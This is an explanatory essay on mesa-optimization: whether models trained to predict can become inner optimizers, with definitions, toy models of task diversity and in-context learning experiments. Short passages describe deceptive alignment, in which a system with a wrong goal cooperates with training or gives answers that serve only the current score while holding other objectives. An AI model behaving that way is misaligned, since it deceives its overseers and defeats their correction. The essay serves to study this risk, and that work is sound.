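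A system's position in the series matters, even without a natural break. For a sheet 13.7 cm wide, both brute-force search and calculus give a good answer, while the lookup table may have no entry. If we instead want a box holding exactly 100 cubic centimetres, brute-force search needs only a new scoring rule, but the one-sixth formula is useless. Systems near the search end adapt more easily to new problems and new objectives. This is a reason to keep asking how much a network searches, even if the answer is never a plain yes or no.

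### A goal kept apart from knowledge

Demski considers another possible definition, which doesn't depend on search. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it represents its objective separately from its world model, meaning its knowledge of how things work, and combines the two to decide what to do. Someone who solves the box problem by calculus qualifies, because they combine the formula for a box's volume with the separate goal of making that volume as large as possible.

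The distinction between a system's goal and its knowledge might matter most, because a separate goal would explain why a system's mistakes all push in one direction. If a network has only picked up a single bad habit, there is little reason to expect its other habits to serve the same wrong goal. The distinction is also part of one account of how a deceptive system could develop, in which training can raise a system's score by improving its knowledge while leaving its goal wrong, until the system cooperates with training as a way to achieve that goal.

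A reader of *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* disagreed that an explicit goal is necessary, arguing that one central value could turn into a set of interlocking heuristics with nearly the same combined effect. The reader thought people often do something like this when they want the benefits of acting on a value without appearing to hold it. A researcher inspecting such a system would find no stored objective, even though its behaviour would still be consistent. Demski, who wrote the post, still saw learned control as the general thing to prevent, but thought it might be easier to build a successful theory around explicit goals.

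### "Any competent policy"

Richard Ngo objected to the term "learned control" because he couldn't see what it excluded. It seemed to him to mean no more than "capable". He proposed saying "competent policy" instead and, where true, adding that the policy searches or learns.

In response, Demski added the condition that the system must not be totally *myopic*. A system that answers each question as well as it can and is indifferent to everything that happens afterwards might be highly competent, and even misaligned, but Demski does not think it systematically steers the world in any particular direction. Ngo thought this revised idea sounded like a version of agency and suggested the name "mesa-agent".

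Demski admitted that he wasn't sure which sense of "myopic" he wanted, and the choice affects whether a thermostat counts as a controller. A thermostat responds to the current temperature without calculating anything about the future. If that makes it totally myopic, then the new condition excludes one of Demski's own examples of control. We could instead call a system myopic only if its outputs don't cumulatively push toward some target. The thermostat would then count as a controller. But to tell whether a text predictor is myopic, we would have to examine how its outputs affect later events, not just note that it predicts one token at a time.

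### When a forecaster starts to look like a learner

Demski's remaining category is *learned learning*, in which a trained system keeps improving at a task after its weights are frozen. This may or may not involve search. The category fits predictors especially well, because a system can get better at predicting without having any goal in the outside world.

Demski uses the example of a weather-forecasting network, trained on weather records and then run with frozen weights, to show how learned learning might appear gradually. In the simplest case, rainy days always come in pairs, so the network forecasts a second rainy day after the first, and nobody would call that learning.

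Suppose wet spells vary in length, with rain on 70% of days that follow a rainy day and 20% of days that follow a sunny one. A single rainy day then raises the forecast from 20% to 70%, which someone could describe as learning from one example. Now suppose rain becomes more likely the longer it has lasted, so the forecast is 70% after one wet day, 80% after two and 90% after three. The frozen network then seems to improve at forecasting rain as it gets more examples of rain.

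In the final case, the rules themselves change over time. Rain and sun alternate for a while, then each day is independent of the last, then two wet days and a dry one repeat. To forecast well, the network has to work out from recent days which pattern currently holds. It still estimates the chance of rain given the record so far, as in the earlier cases, but it begins to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm. Demski says that such a network may just have a very good *conditional model*, one that gives the right probabilities for each possible history, and need not contain a model inside its model, let alone a new agent. He adds that, if the patterns are varied enough, a general way of adapting may be easier to learn than all the specific patterns, and that this might count as inner optimization.

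We can extend the example to separate two things a frozen forecaster might do. The first forecaster trained on only two climates, a dry one where it rains on 20% of days and a wet one where it rains on 80%. The second trained on places with every chance of rain from 0% to 100%. In both training sets, the climates were equally common and each day's weather was independent of the last. Both forecasters are then used in a new place, where it rains every day.

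| Days of rain so far | Forecast after training on two climates | Forecast after training on all climates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 68% | 67% |
| 2 | 76% | 75% |
| 10 | 80% | 92% |

Each of these forecasts is the best possible in its case. After one rainy day, the two-climate forecaster gives the wet climate a probability of 0.8, so its probability of rain the next day is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. After n straight days of rain, the all-climate forecaster's probability of rain the next day is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

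For the first few days, the two forecasters are almost impossible to tell apart. But the two-climate forecaster is only working out which familiar climate it is in, which is *task location*, and its forecast can never exceed 80%. The all-climate forecaster estimates a quantity that could have any value, which is closer to *task learning*.

### Locating a task or learning one

The idea of task location comes from a dispute about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. OpenAI's researchers gave it 50 solved arithmetic problems followed by a new one, and presented its success as evidence that it learned from examples. nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3*, asked what the model could learn from the fiftieth example that it hadn't learned from the first 49. If GPT-3 had already picked up arithmetic from its training text, the examples only showed it that the task was arithmetic. If it had a general ability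 to reason about abstract tasks, it should also have been able to handle fake arithmetics in which the plus sign means something else, but nostalgebraist doubted that it could.

Another of OpenAI's tests impressed nostalgebraist more. The researchers gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle", which means to jump up and down really fast, and GPT-3 used the word in a sentence. They tried this only six times, and GPT-3 succeeded every time. It can't have learned the meaning of "farduddle" in training, although it had surely seen many other definitions followed by examples.

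Demski found the argument about arithmetic plausible and wanted to reserve "learned learning" for systems that really learn new tasks. He granted that the boundary is very fuzzy. Writing a parody of Harry Potter, for instance, draws on much earlier knowledge but may still be a new task.

Researchers still use the distinction. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) cites 2023 work showing that models can recognize a task from examples even without correct labels, and can separately learn input-label pairings absent from their earlier training. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that a model's internal state indicates the general type of task throughout a text. A more detailed representation, which combines evidence from several examples, appears only at certain tokens.

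*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) proposes a way to test for each ability. Experimenters would keep a robot's objects and movements the same and change only what it has to work out from the examples. In one test, the robot would choose between a familiar left-hand bin and a familiar right-hand one, so it would only have to recognize the task. A second test would require it to combine familiar rules in a new way, which falls between locating and learning. The hardest test would require it to match objects of different sizes to slots by a kind of rule that its training never included.

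Shah doubted that there is a sharp difference between a good conditional model and a general learning algorithm. He compared the difference to the one between warm water and hot water, rather than between water and ice. He argued that an agent that tries several slot machines and settles on the best one is doing nothing fundamentally different from a program that plays the video game Pong by looking at where the ball is, since both act on what they observe. He suggested that human reasoning could also count as a very good conditional model.

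The two forecasters support him, because there is no point at which locating turns into learning as we add training climates. If we train the two-climate forecaster on nine climates, with rain on 10%, 20%, up to 90% of days, the highest chance of rain it can forecast rises from 80% to 90%. With 99 climates, from 1% to 99%, it behaves almost exactly like the forecaster that trained on all of them.

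Demski agreed that there is a fuzzy spectrum but thought a system's place on it was very relevant to safety. The training data tightly constrain a system that only locates familiar tasks, while one that learns as it goes has more scope to pursue an unintended goal competently.

Whether training for prediction can produce an inner optimizer therefore depends on the definition.

| Definition | What it includes | Can a predictor meet it? |
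|---|---|---|
| Learned search (the 2019 definition) | Systems that compare options internally against a represented objective | Yes, if training finds a search that improves predictions. Accuracy alone can't show that it has. |
| Learned control, original version | Any competent policy, from tree search to a lookup table | Yes, trivially, if we count accurate prediction as the target. |
| Learned control, not totally myopic | Systems that steer toward a target over time, with or without search | Accuracy isn't enough. The answer depends on what "myopic" means and perhaps on the predictor's effects on later events. |
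| Explicit goal | Systems that keep an objective separate from their world model and combine the two | Possibly, but a good world model doesn't imply a separate goal. |
| Learned learning, including task location | Systems that improve with experience while their weights stay frozen | Yes. The two-climate forecaster already does. |
| Learned learning, new tasks only | Systems that learn tasks their training didn't contain | Possibly. Testing this requires tasks unlike those in training, and some cases will be borderline. |

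## What it means to say that inner optimization is orthogonal to prediction

In AI safety, two properties are often loosely called orthogonal if knowing one doesn't settle the other. Here, the properties are whether the outer objective is predictive accuracy and whether training produces an inner optimizer. Demski describes talking to someone who thought the two were closely linked. This person expected inner optimizers wherever selection favours pursuing goals, as it does in animals and reward-trained agents, but not in a network trained only to predict, such as GPT-3. Demski objected that researchers have little idea when inner optimizers can arise and no formal tools for working it out.

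That is a good reason not to assume that predictors are free of inner optimizers, but it doesn't show that predictors are as likely to contain them as agents are. People who call the two properties orthogonal could mean any of three claims:

- **Weak:** the properties are logically independent. Neither a predictive outer objective nor an inner optimizer implies or excludes the other.
- **Middle:** the variety of the tasks, the class of models and the inductive bias settle whether training produces an inner optimizer. For anyone who knows these, the label "prediction" adds nothing.
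- **Strong:** predictive and non-predictive training produce inner optimizers equally often.

Let I stand for "training produces an inner optimizer" and F for the features listed in the middle claim. The middle claim is that P(I | F, predictive) = P(I | F, non-predictive), and the strong claim is that P(I | predictive) = P(I | non-predictive).

The middle claim can be true when the strong one is false. Suppose that, whatever the objective, training on varied tasks produces an inner optimizer 60% of the time and training on narrow tasks does so 10% of the time. If 80% of predictors but only 30% of other systems are trained on varied tasks, then 50% of the predictors and 25% of the other systems will be inner optimizers. Knowing whether a system is a predictor then helps you guess whether it is an inner optimizer, but only if you don't know how varied its training tasks were.

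### An example of every combination

| Outer objective | Inner optimizer | No inner optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | A network that predicts a chess program's moves by running the same search | A table that stores the program's move for each position in the training data |
| Non-predictive | Human beings | Plants |

The two chess predictors have the same outer objective and the same loss on the training positions. The lookup table shows that training for prediction doesn't guarantee an inner optimizer, since, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, a model that learns the output for every input separately can never be one. The network shows that such training doesn't rule one out. The same is true of the non-predictive objective in the bottom row, because natural selection produced both humans, who are optimizers, and plants, which are not.

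Under the 2019 definition, whether a network is an optimizer depends only on the algorithm it runs. The chess network compares possible moves against a criterion represented inside it, so it is an optimizer even though it uses the result to predict another program's moves. Attributing the search to that program would not change this.

The chess network is hypothetical, but a hypothetical example is enough to establish logical independence. The examples prove only the weak claim, because we could fill in all four cells even if only one predictor in a million but half of all reward-trained agents were inner optimizers.

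### Two other orthogonality theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he called the "orthogonality thesis". A brilliant AI might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

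Like the weak claim, Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible. He notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal would be easy. But his thesis is about agents that already have goals, whereas the claim about prediction is about whether training produces an optimizer. His thesis would be unaffected if no predictor ever became an inner optimizer, but if one did, it would imply that we couldn't tell what the predictor was optimizing for from its skill at prediction alone.

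The pseudonymous writer janus later proposed a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of competence up to the limit of the model's own power. Janus derives this from Bostrom's thesis and the assumption that agents can in principle be predicted. A language model might write a smuggler's plan for crossing a border and then the plan of the customs officer trying to stop him. Improving the model would make it better at predicting foolish characters as well as clever ones. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, think this thesis is basically right, and they hope developers can use it to steer predictors toward useful targets.

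However, the smuggler's goal is not the network's inner objective. A network could write the smuggler's plan by recombining familiar phrases and situations, or by comparing several routes past the checkpoints. Both are compatible with the thesis that predictors can simulate any agent, but only the network that compares routes meets the 2019 definition of an inner optimizer. Janus also argued that we shouldn't assume there is a performer behind the characters that wants to play them, because that is an additional hypothesis for which janus had seen no evidence.

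### Why the label might add nothing

The argument for the middle claim has five premises:

1. Training favours an inner optimizer only if optimizing helps it produce outputs that score well.
2. Tasks differ in how much it helps.
3. The class of models must include systems that can optimize.
4. When several systems score equally well, inductive bias determines which one training finds.
5. A predictive objective makes no difference except through the factors above.

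Hubinger and colleagues express something like the first premise when they call inner optimization "task-independent", in contrast to cases where engineers deliberately train a system to optimize. An inner optimizer appears because optimizing is useful for some other task, whatever it is.

Even if inner optimization is orthogonal to prediction, some tasks are more likely than others to produce an inner optimizer. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a model trained on it doesn't need one, whereas early humans seem to have benefited from optimizing when trying to survive on the savanna. Prediction tasks vary just as much. If rainy days always come in pairs, a forecaster needs only one rule, but a language model has to continue proofs, recipes, arguments and computer programs. In a 2020 discussion, Hubinger said that language modelling met all the conditions for producing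 inner optimizers.

The class of models matters because a network can't carry out a computation that exceeds its capacity. Hubinger and colleagues expect inner optimizers to be more likely in large, flexible models and in models that can store intermediate results. Demski considered whether storage is a reason to treat text predictors differently from the reward-trained agents that researchers had reported learning to learn. Those agents carried a memory from one step to the next, while GPT-3 did not. But GPT-3 processes the preceding text again before producing each token, so it can reconstruct information it would otherwise have to store.

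One commenter found an exception. A network with memory can choose a random number, publish a scrambled version that is very hard to unscramble, and reveal the number later. A network without memory would have to unscramble the published version to recover the number. The commenter then noticed that including the random bits in the network's input would solve this. In any case, memory is part of the architecture, and engineers can train the same architecture for prediction or reward.

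Inductive bias can favour or disfavour inner optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a preference for short programs favours them, since one search routine can replace many stored answers, while a penalty on running time favours answers worked out in advance. It is unclear which tendency is stronger in practice. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent favours in realistic settings, and that these programs are much less likely to involve search than people commonly believe. That uncertainty applies to both predictors and agents, since gradient descent trains both.

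The fifth premise is the most disputable, but Hubinger gave one argument for it. Reinforcement learning can update an agent only after it has acted, so if the agent has to learn something about its situation to act well, the network must do that learning itself while it runs. He argued that the same is true of language modelling, because a model has to infer from the prompt what the writer is trying to do before it can continue the text. Both kinds of training therefore favour networks that can learn while they run, though this ability is itself learned in training and need not involve a search.

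The label could still affect what an inner optimizer optimizes *for*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that any competent predictor probably has to be an inner optimizer "in some capacity", because it can't model the whole world in detail and has to choose where to use its limited computation. But Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think prediction presents the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, because accurate prediction is a simple goal. The routes to deception they consider depend on the intended goal being so complicated that a system understands it before adopting it, or that some other goal is much simpler to represent. This is compatible with the middle claim, which is only about whether an inner optimizer appears.

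### Turning prediction into reward, and back

Another argument for the fifth premise is that we can rewrite any prediction task as a reward task. Treat the predictor's full list of probabilities, q, as its action. When the outcome y occurs, give it this reward:

r = ln q(y)

The reward, ln q(y), is minus the log loss. If the true probabilities are p and the forecast probabilities are q, the average reward is the sum of p(y) ln q(y) over all outcomes y, which is highest when q = p. So where it rains on 80% of days, a forecaster who always says 0.8 still does best.

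The forecaster's action has to be the whole list of probabilities. Suppose the forecaster instead names a single outcome and earns 1 for being right. If the chance of rain is 80% each day, always saying "rain" earns 0.8 on average, while saying it on a random 80% of days earns 0.68. This reward is highest for always naming the most likely outcome, so it doesn't encourage accurate probabilities.

*reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* puts prediction accuracy and game scores in a single category of concrete feedback. It proposes calling the whole category "reinforcement learning", with "actions" defined broadly enough to include mental ones.

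We can also turn a decision task into a prediction task by recording what an expert does in each situation and training a network to predict those choices, using log loss. If the expert always makes the best choice and the network predicts perfectly, a system that acts on the predictions will also make the best choice. The chess network in the table works this way, with a chess program as the expert.

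If the expert finds the best move only 90% of the time in each position, a perfect predictor will give that move a probability of 0.9. A system that samples its moves from those probabilities will make mistakes as often as the expert does, although one that always plays the most likely move will avoid them. Training on an expert's moves also requires an expert who can already do the task fairly well, while training with a reward requires only a way to score the results.

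The rewriting keeps the same best-scoring behaviour but changes the information the learner gets from each attempt. Suppose a language model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four possible next words, and the real text continues with the third. The network calculates these probabilities from a raw score for each word, and the slopes of the log loss with respect to those scores are 0.4, 0.3, −0.8 and 0.1. One step of gradient descent therefore raises the third word's score and lowers the other three.

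Now suppose the model outputs only the first word and gets a reward of 0. The reward shows that this word was wrong, but not which word was right. If the model could keep trying different words at random in the same context, it would need 2.5 tries on average to find the right one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would need about 25,000.

Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes the same contrast. In supervised learning, the learner is given the right answers, so the error indicates which way to change. An evaluation of one attempt doesn't indicate this, so a reward learner has to try alternatives, compare the results and select the better ones. *Associative Reinforcement Learning* adds that when rewards are noisy, the learner has to try each output several times, and that it has to balance earning reward now against gaining information for later.

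This trying and comparing is usually the outer optimizer's work, so it doesn't by itself create a search inside the network. But it could affect which networks training finds and how quickly. If each run of the task includes many attempts, as when an agent faces a new set of slot machines, a network that experiments during the run will get more reward.

The two kinds of training can also assign credit differently over time. A chess player may sacrifice a piece to win ten moves later. Reinforcement learning can credit the sacrifice for the win because, as Demski explains in *Partial Agency* (2019), it tracks how strategies help across time. Training to predict an expert's moves scores each prediction separately, so it rewards the network for predicting the sacrifice only because the expert, who had already done the planning, played it.

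Demski cautions that this is not a direct argument against inner optimizers in predictors. An inner optimizer could have long-term objectives but give answers in training that serve only the current score. Or its objective could concern only its current answer and still be very different from accurate prediction.

The middle claim's list therefore needs a fourth item, the form of the feedback. This includes whether the learner gets the right answer or only a score, and whether training credits an output for later results. With that addition, the label "prediction" plausibly adds nothing. But the addition also partly supports people who think the label matters, since predictive training usually supplies right answers and scores each output separately.

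### Whether the frequencies are equal

There are good reasons to doubt the strong claim, but they point in opposite directions.

Human-written text may make inner optimizers especially likely. People often plan, so a model that predicts their writing benefits from being able to reason about planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system that can reason about optimization could probably use the same machinery to optimize. They also raise the possibility that predicting people requires running something like human judgment, with internal motives for choosing one thing over another. *Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly rejects the idea that a loose collection of heuristics could predict text well enough to reach human-level ability on other tasks, because predicting agents like humans should take some optimization. Many reward-trained systems have much less need to model planners;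 an agent that learns to balance a pole, for instance, never encounters one.

Reward over long tasks favours planning more directly than prediction does. If an agent has to make a hundred moves to reach a goal, improving its internal search can raise its reward by finding better routes. A text predictor benefits from planning only where the writer planned, and only up to the writer's own ability. When it predicts a beginner's chess moves, putting too much probability on the best move increases its loss. Much of its training also involves no plans. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues note that log loss requires a model to predict many "fiddly details", such as which synonym or formatting a writer will use, although they expect larger improvements to come increasingly from high-level modelling.

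Demski rejected a much weaker reason for expecting a difference, which is that text prediction sounds benign while reinforcement learning sounds agentic. People imagine GPT-3 noticing and extending patterns when it improves at a task after seeing a few examples, but they imagine a reward-trained agent pursuing a goal when it improves with its weights frozen. Demski considered this contrast completely spurious because the evidence is the same in both cases, and saw no reason why a learner inside one system should be more agentic than a learner inside the other.

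He was right that how a task sounds is not evidence about what a network computes. But seeing no reason for a difference doesn't establish that the frequencies are equal, and human-written text and long-term reward could each cause one. Nobody has measured the size of either effect, and they would cancel exactly only by coincidence.

The strong claim also depends on which systems we compare. Comparing today's language models with agents trained on simple video games could give a very different answer from comparing them with agents trained to run long software projects. If we compare only systems with equally varied tasks, the same architecture and the same form of feedback, we are testing the middle claim instead.

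## Why varied tasks favour systems that optimize for themselves

According to the middle claim, task variety helps determine whether training produces an inner optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues argue that variety should matter because of when the optimizing takes place.

Suppose a task has about a million (2²⁰) possible policies, and only 1,024 (2¹⁰) of them perform acceptably. Each bit of optimization power halves the set of remaining policies, so a process that guarantees an acceptable policy needs at least 10 bits. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that every level of performance has a minimum like this. The outer optimizer can do all of the required optimization in advance by tuning the system's responses, or the trained system can do some of it when it runs by comparing possible actions.

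Imagine a machine that has to open combination locks, each with 1,024 possible combinations. Identifying the right combination for one lock takes 10 bits. The designer could look up every combination beforehand and store it, which takes 10,000 bits for a thousand locks, or build in a routine that tries combinations until the lock opens. If the routine takes 200 bits of design work, it takes less than storing the combinations when there are more than 20 locks, and it will also open locks the designer never saw.

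Hubinger and colleagues thought most systems in 2019 were closer to the machine with stored combinations. Developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it, so it generally made sense to do most of the optimizing during training and leave the network with well-tuned heuristics.

### A formula for the trade-off

Their toy model has four quantities:

- **N** is the number of tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy.
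- **P** is the outer optimizer's total optimization power in bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- **x** is the number of bits of optimization that the trained system applies to each task when it runs.
- **f(x)** is the number of bits the outer optimizer uses up in producing a system that can do this.

That leaves P − f(x) bits for tuning the system's responses. Since no two tasks share a policy, the tuning has to be divided among all N of them. The system's own x bits go entirely to whichever task it currently faces. The total for each task is therefore:

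(P − f(x))/N + x

The model assumes that the outer optimizer finds the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no greater than P.

Let P be 10,000 and f(x) be 10x², so that each extra bit of inner optimization is harder to produce than the last. Raising x by one bit adds 1 to the total but reduces tuning by about 20x/N. The two balance when x = N/20.

| Tasks (N) | Best x | f(x) | Tuning per task | Total per task | Total with no inner optimization |
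|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 600 | 30 | 9,000 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

Inner optimization improves the total by 0.1% with 20 tasks, 10% with 200 and 90% with 600. At about 632 tasks, producing the inner optimizer uses up all 10,000 bits. Beyond that point, x stays at 31.6 and the system has no tuned responses. In practice, the computing power available when the system runs also limits x.

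To get the general condition, subtract P/N, the total with no inner optimization. The gain is x − f(x)/N, which is positive when:

N > f(x)/x

Inner optimization is worthwhile when the number of tasks exceeds the number of training bits needed per bit of inner optimization. In the example, this ratio, f(x)/x, is 10x, so a 1-bit inner optimizer is worthwhile with more than 10 tasks and a 30-bit one with more than 300.

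The example makes weak inner optimizers unrealistically easy to produce. If even the simplest one takes 500 bits to set up, so that f(x) = 500 + 10x², then f(x)/x never falls below about 141, and the best system for 141 or fewer tasks has only tuned responses.

Hubinger and colleagues use the model to explain why plants behave more simply than animals. Natural selection has to spread its optimization over a huge range of circumstances, so the responses it tunes must be simple, whereas a nervous system can use information about the animal's immediate surroundings. The model also suggests the precaution of training many narrow systems instead of a single general one.

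The formula does not depend on whether the outer objective is predictive accuracy. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the argument, asked for a note that a predictor trained on varied enough data could also become an inner optimizer, because researchers might overlook this possibility.

The objective could still affect the values in the formula. A right answer carries more information than a reward, so a predictor may get a larger P from the same number of training steps. But P does not appear in the condition N > f(x)/x, so a larger P would not change how many tasks it takes to favour inner optimization. If predictive training makes inner optimizers harder to produce, f(x) is larger and it takes more tasks to favour one, but we cannot determine from the formula whether this is so.

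### Bits that overlap and costs that grow

Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions. One is that bits from tuning and bits from inner optimization add up. Suppose a game offers 1,024 moves, and a system's tuned heuristics always pick one of the best 32, which provides 5 bits of optimization. Its internal search, used alone, would also pick one of the best 32. Together they provide 10 bits only if the search can identify the best of those 32 moves. If its criterion is too crude to distinguish among them, the total is still 5 bits.

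Tuning and search can also help each other. A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play. If tuned heuristics pick out three promising moves in each position, the same effort is enough to look 12 moves ahead.

The model also assumes that f(x) doesn't depend on N, on the grounds that an optimization algorithm looks much the same whatever it is applied to. One commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* called this blatantly false for anything less than an idealized all-purpose optimizer. A practical optimizer needs built-in knowledge of its tasks, or it will repeat work that training has already done. For example, finding the longest path through a network is very hard in general but easy if every link runs one way and there are no loops. A routine that relies on this shortcut fails on other networks, so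 more varied tasks may require a more elaborate optimizer. A co-author agreed that f(x) would vary, but expected tasks to differ mainly in how much optimization they need.

The argument can still hold if f(x) grows with the number of tasks, N. If f(x) is 10x²√N, a 10-bit inner optimizer is worthwhile with more than 10,000 tasks instead of more than 100. But if f(x) grows in proportion to N, adding tasks never makes inner optimization more worthwhile.

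Another commenter questioned whether a system would get its full x bits on an unfamiliar task. Search works only if the system can tell what its options are, what they lead to and how good the results would be. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, had the exact rules of each game built in. A network that had to learn the rules might search through moves the game doesn't allow.

### What the tasks have in common

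The conclusion depends most heavily on the assumption that the tasks share nothing. Under that assumption, an inner optimizer is the only thing that training can build once and use on every task. But real training data contain many other reusable things, such as grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge. One commenter gave the example of GPT-2, an early language model that did well on many tasks by using the same policy, predicting the next word.

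We can add this to the model. Suppose a share s of the tuning helps with every task, and only the rest has to be divided. The total for each task becomes:

(P − f(x)) × (s + (1 − s)/N) + x

This is the original formula with N replaced by a smaller, effective number of tasks, 1/(s + (1 − s)/N), which can never exceed 1/s. With 600 tasks and the original f(x), the results are:

| Share of tuning that helps every task | Effective number of tasks | Best x | Gain from inner optimization |
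|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 30 | 15 bits |
| 1% | 86 | 4.3 | 2.1 bits |
| 10% | 9.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 bits |

Even 1% of shared tuning removes most of the gain. It also limits the effective number of tasks to 100, so an inner optimizer that takes 500 bits to set up never produces a net gain, however many tasks there are.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests that shared structure matters in practice. In its analysis, a model trained on diverse tasks first learns what they have in common and then learns their distinct parts much more quickly. Each new task therefore needs less tuning than the original formula implies.

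However, the tasks may be similar in that the same kind of search works on all of them. Hubinger and colleagues point out that chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, but a tree search guided by heuristics plays well in all three. An inner optimizer is more useful when tasks share a need for search, and less useful when they share answers or heuristics.

### Stored tasks and general methods in small predictors

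Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested a similar trade-off in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by training small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on different numbers of prediction tasks. Each task had a hidden rule that multiplied eight inputs by eight fixed numbers, then added the results and some noise. The network saw up to 16 examples and had to predict the output for each one from those before it.

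It could do this by storing the rules from training and averaging the ones that fit the examples so far, or by using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates any such rule from examples. With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved as if they had stored the rules, and they did badly on new rules. With more tasks, they moved toward ridge regression. Beyond a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training brought them closer to it, although storing the rules would have given a lower training loss.

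*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift in every setting it examined. In the mathematical model in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on new data rises during training with 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked out how much data it takes to learn each method. Their documents come from D topics, each a fixed set of probabilities for the K words in a vocabulary. A specialised predictor stores the topics and infers which one a document comes from. An in-context predictor counts the words in the document. After t words, it gives a word that has appeared c times a probability of (c + 1)/(t + K). With a vocabulary of two words, "rain" and "sun", this is the rule that the all-climate forecaster followed.

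The data needed to learn the specialised method grow in proportion to D, while the amount needed to learn the counting rule doesn't depend on D. Both predictions held for one-layer transformers. This matches the toy model's contrast between tuning, which has to cover every task, and an inner method, which needs a fixed amount of resources.

But Cagnetta and Christensen also found that the network stops using the general method once the words in the training data outnumber the D × K probabilities that define the topics. It then specialises and gets worse at predicting new topics. The toy model doesn't capture this because it sets no limit on how many bits are useful. A 10-bit lock needs only 10, so a designer who has stored every combination gains from a search routine only if there is a new lock to open.

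They argue that this reversal is inevitable unless something limits the network or its training. Raventós and colleagues saw no reversal above the threshold, even when they trained their smaller networks four times as long, on about a billion sequences. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also hypothesizes that above some number of tasks, a network never switches to memorizing them. A shortage of data seems unlikely to explain the results of Raventós and colleagues, but a limit on the networks or their training could. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered their threshold, and adding layers to the smaller network raised it. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) found that the parts of a small transformer that memorize and generalize are largely independent, and that a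 scaling law for memorization determines the threshold.

These experiments support the claim that varied tasks favour methods that adapt while the system runs, even if the outer objective is prediction. They don't show that variety favours search. The counting rule doesn't compare options, and ridge regression can be solved by formula, which makes it a direct solution in Manheim's sense. The networks have learned to learn, but they aren't necessarily inner optimizers by the 2019 definition.

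### Adapting before the next update

Hubinger points out that reinforcement learning can update an agent only after it has acted. This gives a separate reason for inner adaptation. Suppose one of two slot machines always pays $1 and the other never pays, and the casino chooses at random which is which before each session of 100 pulls. A policy that ignores the results earns $50 per session on average. One that tries a machine and switches if it doesn't pay earns $99.50. If gradient descent updates the weights only between sessions, its updates come too late to help in the current session, and the results don't help predict which machine will pay in the next. It can therefore raise average earnings above $50 only by producing a policy that uses the results within each session to find the paying machine.

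One participant in the debate about learned learning objected that gradient descent could update the weights after every pull. Hubinger replied that even then, each update comes too late to affect the pull it follows. So the argument strictly holds only for what the system must work out before the next update. Over a whole session, the argument is about speed, since small weight changes may adapt the system too slowly and each new session may require undoing them. A language model with frozen weights gets no updates, so it has to do all its adapting to a prompt internally.

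*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar division between a slow outer process and a fast inner one. It cites Tooby and Cosmides's point that natural selection can't adjust an organism's behaviour to suit the particular situation it is in. It also gives the example of a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, which provides a single bit of information about millions or billions of decisions. A manager who follows weekly sales acts as the inner process and can react much sooner, but sales may be the wrong criterion, and the manager might increase them in a way that ruins the company.

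In the discussion of *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post about agents that learned to explore slot machines, Shah argued that the result was unsurprising and provided roughly no evidence that the network contained a search algorithm. The example above supports his argument, because "switch if the first pull doesn't pay" solves the task completely without planning.

### Tic-tac-toe and chess

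Search should be most useful where stored responses can't cover every situation. In tic-tac-toe, each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹, or 19,683, boards, and a few rules are enough for perfect play. If each position in chess allows 30 legal moves, there are about 590 trillion possible sequences of ten moves. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like search.

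A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* disagreed, expecting that a large enough network with enough training could play well using only a very large set of heuristics. Networks have since become very good at chess without a search program. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski report in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) that some reach human master strength in a single pass through the network. These networks' ratings depend on their opponents. One scored 2,895 against people in online blitz games but 2,299 in a tournament of chess engines. Search still helps, though. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a network from the Leela Chess Zero project achieved online ratings above 2,600 on its own, while Leela with tree search competes for the title of strongest engine.

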